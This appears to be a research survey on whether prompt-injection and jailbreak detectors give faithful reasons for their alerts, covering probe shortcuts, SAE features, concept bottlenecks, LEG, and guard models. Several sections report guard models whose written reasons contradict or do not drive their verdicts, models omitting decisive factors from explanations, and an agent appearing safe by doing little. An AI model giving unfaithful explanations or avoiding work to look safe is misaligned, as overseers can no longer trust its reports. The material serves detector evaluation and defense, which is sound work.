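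The post presents named features as a way to protect privacy, since customers may not want an outside company to read their conversations and the features can describe a prompt without revealing it. But an analyst who can't read the prompt can't check whether a signal describes it accurately.

Zenity Labs also gives a fuller description of the feature listed in Fomin's table as "Harmful AI responses", which made the second-largest contribution to the flagged prompt. According to the post, the feature detects conversations "from LMSYS chat data" with incorrect, inconsistent or potentially harmful answers. The shorter name leaves out the source of the text. The description may mention the source only because the examples used for naming came from there, but an analyst looking for shortcuts would want to see it, and a well-edited signal would probably omit it.

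### Removing the shortcuts changes almost nothing

When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features, the SAE classifier's AUC on new datasets barely moved, from 0.867 to 0.866. If those features had caused its failures there, removing them should have improved its results. The appendix describes these figures as averages over the datasets that contain both classes, while the main text calls them pooled. Some individual datasets changed more, including a gain of 2.8 points on one and a loss of 2.4 on another. On Gemma, removing the 22 shortcuts raised accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.7 points.

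The proposed explanation is redundancy, meaning that other features carry much of the same information and make up for the ones removed. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The later *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the shortcuts do not causally account for the gap. That seems right for these features, but clues to the source could be spread thinly over many of the SAE's other features.

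Another experiment suggests that some clues to a prompt's source are also clues to an attack. Fomin removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the datasets. This lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02. The effects on individual datasets were much larger, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. A request for a secret password, for example, suggests both that a prompt comes from Mosscap and that it is an attack, so it is both a shortcut and a genuine reason to flag the prompt.

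A stable AUC also doesn't show that a feature had no effect on the alerts. Suppose every attack in a test set contains all three phrases from the toy email, and the harmless messages contain none. The attacks have a logit of 3 and the harmless messages have a logit of −3. If a developer sets the footer's weight to zero, the attacks drop to −1 but still rank above every harmless message, so the AUC is 1 before and after. But the detector goes from catching every attack to catching none, because −1 is below the threshold of 0. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show which features pushed a message over the threshold, which is what a signal is meant to report.

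Redundancy also affects what a signal can accurately show about a single alert. Suppose the footer's 4 points come from two features, 2 from an unsubscribe link and 2 from the mailing list's address. Removing either one from the toy email leaves a logit of 1 and the alert remains, but removing both stops it. It would be wrong to describe the link as either the cause or irrelevant, and there may be no single cause. A signal can still show that the link added 2 points, that the alert would remain without it, and that removing both the link and the address would stop the alert.

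### When the last word gives the answer away

Researchers can find some shortcuts without any retention formula by comparing the attack prompts with the harmless ones and making them alike in the respects that shouldn't matter. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) did this for probes meant to catch a language-model agent that is about to smuggle out secret data in encoded form. It used 20 malicious prompts that ask the agent to encode credentials with a tool and 20 harmless prompts that ask it to do some other computation with a tool. The probes read the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt and reached a perfect AUC of 1.000 at every layer.

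That was suspicious because it included the embedding layer, the lookup table that gives each token its starting vector before the language model takes the surrounding words into account. A probe there can use only the identity of the last token. The malicious prompts ended in 13 different tokens and the harmless ones in 5, with no token in both groups, so the last token alone was enough to tell them apart.

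Revankar and colleagues then replaced the end of every prompt with the same sentence, and the AUC at the embedding layer fell to 0.500, which is chance. Adding a block of credentials to the harmless prompts without changing their endings had made no difference at that layer. A signal such as "attempt to smuggle out credentials" would have been true of all 20 malicious prompts but unrelated to how the embedding-layer probe scored them.

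Probes on the later layers passed the test, with an average AUC of 0.999 when the endings were matched and 0.977 when both the endings and the credentials were matched. They were therefore using more than the last word. But with only 40 prompts, other differences between the two groups could easily remain, and each control rules out only the shortcut it was designed to remove.

### Other ways to match attacks with harmless text

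Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied a model that operates websites by looking at screenshots. Attackers can target such a model with a banner that contains instructions. A probe trained to separate clean screens from attacked ones reached an AUC of 0.998. The researchers then drew other banners in the same place, with the same font and colours, and scored them with the same probe:

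| Banner | AUC against clean screens | AUC of the real attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 0.998 | |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe did not distinguish the attack from gibberish, so most of its success seems to come from detecting a banner with text on it. It scored the real attack above the harmless instructions fairly often, so the content may have some influence. The evidence is thin because there were 20 test tasks and only five different harmless instructions. The gibberish also kept the attacks' characters and punctuation, and the probe may have responded to those.

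Li and colleagues also tested attacks hidden in a page's text and in tool results, where the probe's AUCs were 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier given only four numbers, including the prompt's length and how much longer it was than its clean version, reached 1.000 on both. That result was guaranteed, because adding an attack always makes the prompt longer. A deployed detector also has no clean version to compare with. A fairer comparison used harmless text of about the same length as the attack. The probe's AUCs were then 0.355 and 0.362, so it usually gave the harmless text the higher score.

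The researchers conclude that we can say such a probe distinguishes clean inputs from this kind of attack on this data, but not that it detects malicious content. The same rule should apply to a signal's name, so "text banner on the page" would be a defensible name for what this probe found, but not "malicious instruction".

Two papers from October 2026 match attacks and harmless prompts on more features. In one, Gupta and Tembey put all their attacks and all 1,000 harmless prompts into one template, with the same system message and the same division into a task and outside content, so a detector can't use layout to tell them apart. The best overall AUC was 0.836 on one model and 0.935 on the other, each from a different method. They warn that wording, length, source or attack type could still explain some of the differences they found between successful and failed attacks.

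David and Fomin add a short instruction after every prompt, so that all the prompts end in the same words, and apply the probe at the end of it. They tested this on 13 benchmarks, leaving out one at a time and comparing each dataset's attacks with one shared pool of harmless prompts. On Llama, an instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign raised the average AUC from 0.898 to 0.936. To check whether the word "malicious" was responsible, they replaced the two labels with A and B, and the AUC was 0.934. An irrelevant fact about the ocean didn't help, so the extra text alone wasn't responsible either. The gain was smaller on Gemma and slight on Qwen. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects real harmfulness, and the shared pool doesn't settle that question, because many of the attacks and harmless prompts still come from different sources.

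*False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes with more than 98 percent accuracy on familiar data had learned trigger words and typical patterns of instruction, which is a reason for caution. In one of its controls, a language model paraphrases the instructions, much as in the rewording test for a signal's name.

All these controls depend on somebody suspecting the right shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a wider search, in which a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but aren't needed for the task. Each pattern comes with a yes-or-no test that a program can run on any text, such as whether a message ends with an unsubscribe line. A second language model then edits texts so that researchers can check whether the pattern affects the classifier. Unlike retention, these edits can expose a shortcut that several datasets share,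 and they test the classifier as it stands. But they can only test patterns that the first model proposed.

A detector's training data may also include the benchmark itself. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) searched training data for the opening words of known attacks from BIPIA and for all 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent. If a detector has trained on those strings, a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence that it can detect new attacks, and leaving the dataset out of a later test does not undo that exposure. Only two of the detectors in the study had enough public information about their training data for such a search. For the others, an outsider who suspects a shortcut has to look for it by editing texts and checking how the score changes.

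## Can a detector be built so that its signals are its reasons?

Editing texts and watching the score is slow, and it only tests reasons someone has thought of. A developer still designing a detector can instead make the score depend on the signals, so nobody has to work out afterwards what the detector reacted to.

One way to check whether a detector's signals are its reasons is to ask whether it could reach the same verdicts without the part that produces the signals. If it could, its verdicts don't depend on the signals, and the signals could be wrong without affecting detection.

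| Design | Signal | Does the decision pass through it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of named features | The features that contributed most | Yes |
| Concept bottleneck | Scores for a short list of named concepts | Yes |
| Evidence selection | The only words the classifier sees | Yes |
| Nearest-neighbour detection | The known attack that the message resembles | Yes |
| Second output | Words that a separate output marks as evidence | No |
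| Guard model | A written assessment, followed by a verdict | Partly |

### Adding up named features

If a detector's logit is a weighted sum of named features plus a bias, each feature's contribution to the logit can be calculated exactly rather than estimated. Fomin's classifier on SAE features works this way. It was less accurate than a classifier on raw activations for one language model and more accurate for another.

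A weighted sum of nameless coordinates is just as exact but explains nothing, unless one can trace it back to the words. An unusually simple detector allows that. Thapliyal reports that logistic regression on averaged token vectors from a small language model, Mamba-130M, reached an AUC of 1.0 on three collections of harmful prompts, matching or beating the more elaborate detector in the same paper. The vectors appear to come straight from the model's lookup table, before any layer has mixed in the surrounding words. If so, each token has a fixed vector *e*, and for a prompt of *n* tokens the logit is

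*z* = (*w*·*e*₁ + *w*·*e*₂ + … + *w*·*e*ₙ) / *n* + *b*

Every token then has a fixed score, *w*·*e*, and the system can print each word's exact contribution. The analyst can read these contributions without knowing what each of the 768 coordinates represents.

But such a detector ignores word order and context, so "kill" counts the same in "kill a process" and "kill a person". The perfect AUC is weak evidence that this doesn't matter, because the test used only 80 harmless prompts. The elaborate detector's training data included 100 goals from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful behaviours, so the regression may have trained on some of its test attacks too. In a broader comparison, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* found that encoders did best overall, but a simple word-based model stayed competitive on a benchmark of hard cases. The accuracy lost by using a readable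 model therefore depends on the traffic.

### An exact explanation with the wrong name

In a concept bottleneck, a network turns the text into scores for a few named concepts, and a small head computes the threat score from those scores alone. An analyst who thinks a concept score is wrong can therefore change it and recalculate the threat score.

*ConceptGuard* (2025) comes close to this design for jailbreaks, but it takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder instead of a list written in advance. The autoencoder was trained on 1,500 prompts from three red-teaming datasets. The test attacks came from another dataset, BeaverTails. GPT-4.1 wrote the harmless prompts, which were general questions, so a concept that only recognised GPT-4.1's style would do well on the test.

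The toy detector shows how badly an exact explanation can mislead. Suppose its developer names the first coordinate "override attempt" and the second "file request". The names look reasonable, since an override phrase raises only the first coordinate and a file request raises only the second. For the toy email, the system prints:

> Override attempt: 3 points. File request: 3 points.

The contributions add up to all 6 points, so the unexplained share is zero. But 4 of those points come from the footer, which raises both coordinates. The harmless newsletter gets 2 points for each concept, so its alert lists an override attempt and a file request, though the newsletter contains neither.

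The developer has to test the names to find the mistake, because rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal it. This means collecting messages with and without override attempts and checking whether the first coordinate separates the two groups. The test works only if some of the harmless messages have footers.

Suppose the developer instead trains each concept on its own labels, and the network learns the concepts correctly. The email now scores (1, 1) and the newsletter (0, 0). With a new head that has weights of 2 and a bias of −3, the email gets a probability of 0.73 and the newsletter 0.05. This fixes both the explanation and the detector, but somebody has to label examples of every concept. An attack that fits none of the concepts also scores (0, 0), so its probability is 0.05 too. The developer could catch such attacks by adding an unnamed coordinate, but then part of the decision would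 bypass the concepts again.

### Letting the classifier see only the evidence

Another design uses a selector, which picks a few words from the message, and a classifier, which receives only those words. The selected words are the signal. Words that the selector leaves out can't affect the classifier directly.

The detector has to select the words before encoding them. Otherwise, the selected words' vectors would carry information from the rest of the email, and the footer could raise the score through the vector for "disregard".

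Even when the selector runs before the classifier, training them together can produce a code between them. The selector reads the whole email, so it could pass on "Dear" for attacks and "Regards" for harmless messages, and the classifier would learn which word marks an attack. The analyst would see exactly what the classifier used, but not why the email looked like an attack. Training the classifier separately on ordinary text prevents the code. But the selector could still pick the override phrase only in emails that have a footer, and the footer would then determine the verdict without appearing in the evidence.

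A short selection can also reduce accuracy. In the word-by-word breakdown of the toy email, the nine most influential words add 2 points, which gives a logit of −1 and a probability of 0.27. No nine words from that email would trigger the original detector, so its developer would have to train a new one that works from less text. The design also runs two networks in sequence. If the selector were as large as Reflex-Guard's encoder, encoding time would rise from about 35 to 70 milliseconds.

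### Citing a known attack

A nearest-neighbour detector keeps a library of embeddings of known attacks. It compares each new message *u* with every stored attack *v*, usually by the cosine of the angle between them,

similarity = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

and raises an alert if the highest similarity passes a threshold. The signal is the matching attack, which an analyst can read next to the message.

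The match triggered the alert, so if the developer deletes that attack from the library and nothing else is close enough, the alert disappears. But the match doesn't show what the two texts have in common, which could be the method of attack or just the topic, language or layout. Suppose the library contains the toy email, (3, 3). The harmless newsletter, (2, 2), has a similarity of 1.00 to it because both vectors point the same way, while an attack with only the override phrase, (1, 0), has a similarity of 0.71. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector would miss the attack and flag the newsletter, correctly citing the toy email as the match.

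The developer can reduce such errors by also storing harmless messages and showing the analyst both the closest attack and the closest harmless message. An analyst who sees that a message is equally close to an attack and to a newsletter has good reason to doubt the alert. But to find out which words produced the match, the analyst needs an attribution of the similarity, which has the same problems as explaining a score afterwards.

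With embeddings of 384 numbers, comparing a message with 100,000 stored attacks takes about 38 million multiplications, far fewer than the encoder needs for a message of ordinary length. Adding a new attack to the library requires no retraining. The main weakness in detection is that an attack unlike any in the library gets a low score.

### A second output that marks the evidence

Developers can avoid most of these drawbacks by leaving the classifier unchanged and adding a second output that highlights suspicious words. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, ACL 2026) describes such a system, called LEG. It screens for unsafe prompts in general, such as requests for help with explosives, and not only for prompt injection.

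LEG's encoder gives each token a vector *h*ᵢ that reflects its context. One output uses a learned weighted average of these vectors to classify the whole prompt as safe or unsafe. The other classifies each token separately. For a prompt that asks how to hack into an account and steal personal data, LEG returns "unsafe" and the words "hack", "steal" and "personal data".

The two outputs share an encoder and train together, but the word labels never feed into the prompt verdict. Deleting the word output after training would leave every verdict unchanged. The shared encoder makes it plausible that the two outputs rely on similar information, but the design doesn't guarantee it, so only experiments can show that the marked words are the reasons for the verdict.

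The word output needed training labels, which the datasets didn't have. Islam and Surdeanu got them from GPT-4o-mini by asking why each prompt is considered safe and why it is considered unsafe. For an unsafe prompt, if the model rejected the premise that it was safe and accepted that it was unsafe, they kept the words that appeared in both answers. If the model accepted the false premise, they used the prompt without word labels. They present this as a way to counteract confirmation bias, the tendency of a language model to justify whatever a question assumes.

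The filter produced word labels for 65.7 percent of the prompts in the AEGIS2.0 dataset, 66.7 percent in WildGuardMix and 85.8 percent in ToxicChat. The prompts left without word labels are probably the more ambiguous ones, which an analyst would most want explained.

The training procedure also gives extra weight to mistakes on words whose use is lopsided. It multiplies the usual loss for a token by

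1 + *δ*(1 − *p*)^γ

where *p* is the probability that LEG gave the correct label and *γ* controls how quickly the extra weight fades as *p* rises. *δ* is the difference between the word's counts in safe and unsafe contexts, divided by their sum. A word with 90 unsafe uses and 10 safe ones gets *δ* = 0.8. If the token's label goes against the word's usual use, as with "kill" in "kill a computer process", *δ* is zero. The complete loss did better than a plain one in 22 of 36 comparisons, so it helps only modestly.

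Adding the explanations did not make the largest LEG model worse at detection. Its F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, was 87.5 for unsafe prompts in AEGIS2.0, compared with 87.4 for the same encoder without the word output. On ToxicChat, the explanations raised the large model's F1 by 4 points but lowered the medium-sized model's by 8. The large model takes about 15 milliseconds per prompt on a data-centre GPU.

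### What LEG's explanation scores measure

Islam and Surdeanu compared LEG's marked words with the labels from GPT-4o-mini. They did the same for SHAP, for LIME and for a model that only labels words and gives no verdict on the prompt. These are the F1 scores of the large models, each tested on the dataset it learned from:

| Source of the words | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
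| LEG | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |
| Word labeller without a verdict | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| SHAP | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |

The word labeller doesn't give a verdict on the whole prompt, so the words it marks can't be faithful to one. It still beats SHAP by 24 points on AEGIS2.0. The scores measure plausibility, which here means agreement with a language model about which words look unsafe. If a classifier had learned to react to mailing-list footers, a perfectly faithful attribution method would mark the footer and lose points for it.

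SHAP and LIME explained a separately trained classifier instead of LEG, which further weakens the comparison. Their low scores could mean that their attributions were wrong or that the classifier relied on words GPT-4o-mini wouldn't have chosen.

GPT-4o-mini's labels are also only a rough guide to what people would mark. One person labelled 50 prompts from each test set and agreed moderately with GPT-4o-mini, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.44 and 0.55. Many differences were about how much text to mark, such as "kill" versus "kill someone". Against the person's labels, the large LEG model scored 66.1, 58.4 and 50.4 on the three datasets, beating GPT-4o-mini on the first two. These scores are respectable, but they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

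### What the masking test shows

Islam and Surdeanu tested faithfulness separately. They masked the words that LEG had marked as unsafe with the most confidence and classified the prompts again. For the medium-sized model, the F1 for unsafe prompts fell as follows:

| Words masked | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 87.1 | 67.4 |
| Top one | 66.7 | 83.3 | 63.2 |
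| Top two | 52.0 | 80.5 | 56.4 |
| Top three | 40.4 | 77.0 | 37.1 |

On AEGIS2.0, masking three words cut the share of unsafe prompts that LEG caught from about 86 to 26 percent, assuming precision stayed near 87 percent. The marked words clearly affect the verdicts, and Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the explanations are faithful.

That conclusion requires a comparison with masking other words. The January 2026 preprint reports no such comparison in its main text or thirteen appendices, either with random words or with the words SHAP would choose. Given the cases of random dominance described earlier, a large drop alone doesn't show that the marked words matter most.

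Masking any list of harmful words should also lower the score. Masking "explosives" in a question about making explosives removes most of what makes the question dangerous, so a good detector should give the question a lower score. Words that a person chose without using LEG would probably pass the same test.

Random words would therefore be a fairly easy control to beat. Masking the words chosen by the word labeller, which has no access to LEG's verdict, would be more informative. If that lowered the F1 as much as masking LEG's own words did, LEG's explanations would contain nothing specific to its classifier. SHAP applied to LEG itself would be the other useful control. If masking SHAP's words lowered the F1 more than masking LEG's did, SHAP would be the better guide to LEG's reasons, despite its poor agreement with GPT-4o-mini.

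The results on WildGuardMix are less impressive even without a control. At the same assumed precision, LEG still caught about 69 percent of unsafe prompts after its three most confidently marked words were removed, compared with 87 percent before. Other marked words may have been enough to trigger those alerts, but an analyst who sees only the top three would often see reasons that weren't necessary for the alert. The medium-sized model takes 8 milliseconds per prompt, so a system could easily check this for every alert.

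### Guard models that write their reasons

A guard model is a language model that checks prompts or answers for another model. Many recent guard models write an assessment before giving a verdict, so the assessment can influence the verdict. But the original prompt is still part of the guard's input, so the verdict need not depend on the assessment.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, found that guards sometimes give verdicts that contradict their own assessments. Some outputs identified a harmful request and then called it safe, while others described a harmless request and then blocked it. The researchers used evaluator models to judge whether each assessment applied the safety policy correctly and whether the verdict followed from the assessment. Training for this consistency raised a 7-billion-parameter guard's combined score on prompts from 8.02 to 9.39, and its average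 F1 from 69.9 to 81.6.

Consistency makes an alert less confusing, but it doesn't make the stated reason the real one. A guard could reach its verdict from a footer and then write a sound argument for that verdict every time. The training data may encourage this, because the model that wrote the example assessments was given the correct verdict and then justified it, as in a post-hoc explanation. A more consistent guard can also be less accurate. In one comparison in the study, a standard method of training on preferences scored 9.65 for consistency on prompts, higher than ConsisGuard, but had a lower F1.

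*RFEval* (2026) sets a stricter standard for reasoning models in general: the answer must be consistent with the reasoning and also be influenced by it. To test for influence, the researchers insert reasoning that argues for something else and check whether the model's position changes. The same test on a guard would replace "this asks the assistant to ignore its instructions" with an argument that the prompt is harmless. If the verdict never changed, that would suggest the written reasons don't influence it.

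A related experiment on agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, was discouraging. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studied guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's planned action and pass the prediction on as a warning. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the predictions with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points, although the agent completed fewer tasks. The safety benefit didn't depend on the content of the warnings. Inverting the predictions gave a safety score of 90.1 but a task completion score of only 13.7, which suggests that the agent was often safe because it did little.

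*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) changed one factor at a time in safety decisions and compared the effect with the models' explanations. The models did not mention some factors that often changed their decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also mentioned an increased probability in 92 to 97 percent of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30 percent of cases. The omissions are the clearer failure, because a factor can influence a decision without changing it. The paper tested general models making decisions, and guards trained for one task may behave differently.

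*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Chua and Evans put a cue into multiple-choice questions and checked whether models mentioned it when it influenced their answers. Models trained to reason step by step did so much more reliably than ordinary ones. But the tasks were artificial and nobody was trying to deceive the models, so the advantage may not carry over to a guard facing an attacker.

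A written reason can also be false about the input. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, studied guards that check images as well as text. The guards' explanations often described things that weren't in the picture, or gave a wrong safety meaning to things that were. Neither higher accuracy nor larger models consistently reduced the problem. Such an explanation might still be faithful. If a guard blocked a picture because it misclassified an umbrella as a gun, an explanation that mentioned a gun would give the real reason and help the analyst find the error.

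### Reasons rebuilt after the verdict

Writing an assessment for every prompt is slow, and *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) questions the common belief that guards need to write one. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) tried to keep the reasoning without having the guard write it out. They started with ARBITER, a guard that writes the best case for a prompt being safe, the best case for it being unsafe, and a comparison of the two.

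Their faster guard, LR-GUARD, replaces the text with 32 extra tokens whose internal vectors serve the same purpose in a single pass. They trained these vectors to resemble ARBITER's internal states. After the verdict, a separate component can turn the vectors into readable text on request.

These are the costs and F1 scores on WildGuardMix, with prompts processed one at a time on the same type of GPU:

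| System | Time per prompt | F1, unsafe prompts | F1, marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEG, large | 0.015 s | 87.7 | 75.8 |
| LR-GUARD without text | 0.51 s | 88.9 | 78.2 |
| LR-GUARD with rebuilt text | 2.80 s | 88.9 | 78.2 |
| ARBITER | 9.82 s | 89.1 | 78.1 |

ARBITER takes about 670 times as long as LEG for a gain of 1.4 points in detection. LR-GUARD does nearly as well without writing any reasoning, so a guard trained this way evidently doesn't need the text to reach accurate verdicts.

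The rebuilt text never feeds back into the decision, so LR-GUARD's explanations are post-hoc even though they come from inside the guard. One person compared 100 of them with ARBITER's originals and judged that all three parts kept their meaning in 72. The rebuilt comparison agreed with LR-GUARD's own verdict in 85 cases. In the other 15, an analyst would have read an explanation that didn't support the decision.

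Islam and colleagues also swapped the internal vectors between prompts. Vectors from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered LR-GUARD's confidence in the correct answer, while vectors from a prompt with the same label raised it on average. This is good evidence that the vectors influence the verdict. It doesn't show that the text describes the vectors correctly, because the component that writes the text learned to reproduce the arguments of a different model, ARBITER.

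### The case for explaining afterwards

All the designs that pass the decision through the signal require a new detector, so they don't help a company that wants reasons from the one it already runs. Removal and LIME work even on a detector that the company rents from someone else. They also leave every verdict unchanged, so they don't reduce accuracy. That is a strong argument for them when a system's main job is to stop attacks, because an operator would be foolish to miss many more attacks in return for better explanations of the ones it catches.

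Post-hoc methods can also find unexpected reasons. LEG's word output was trained to match GPT-4o-mini's judgments of what is unsafe, so it would be unlikely to mark a mailing-list footer. Removing phrases from the toy email shows that the detector relies on the footer. In that case, the post-hoc explanation is faithful, while the detector's built-in output is only plausible.

The argument against post-hoc attribution is that it is an estimate, and its user has to choose a baseline, decide how to remove words and test the result. A weighted sum of named features needs none of these steps, although somebody still has to test whether the names describe the features correctly. A simpler detector is also sometimes just as accurate as a more complex one.

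An operator can run an existing detector alongside one built on named features and raise an alert when either score passes its threshold. When the named-feature score passes, the features' contributions to that score explain a result that was enough to raise the alert. When only the existing detector's score passes, the system can show a post-hoc attribution labeled as an estimate. This setup keeps every detection the operator had before but adds any false alarms raised only by the second detector.
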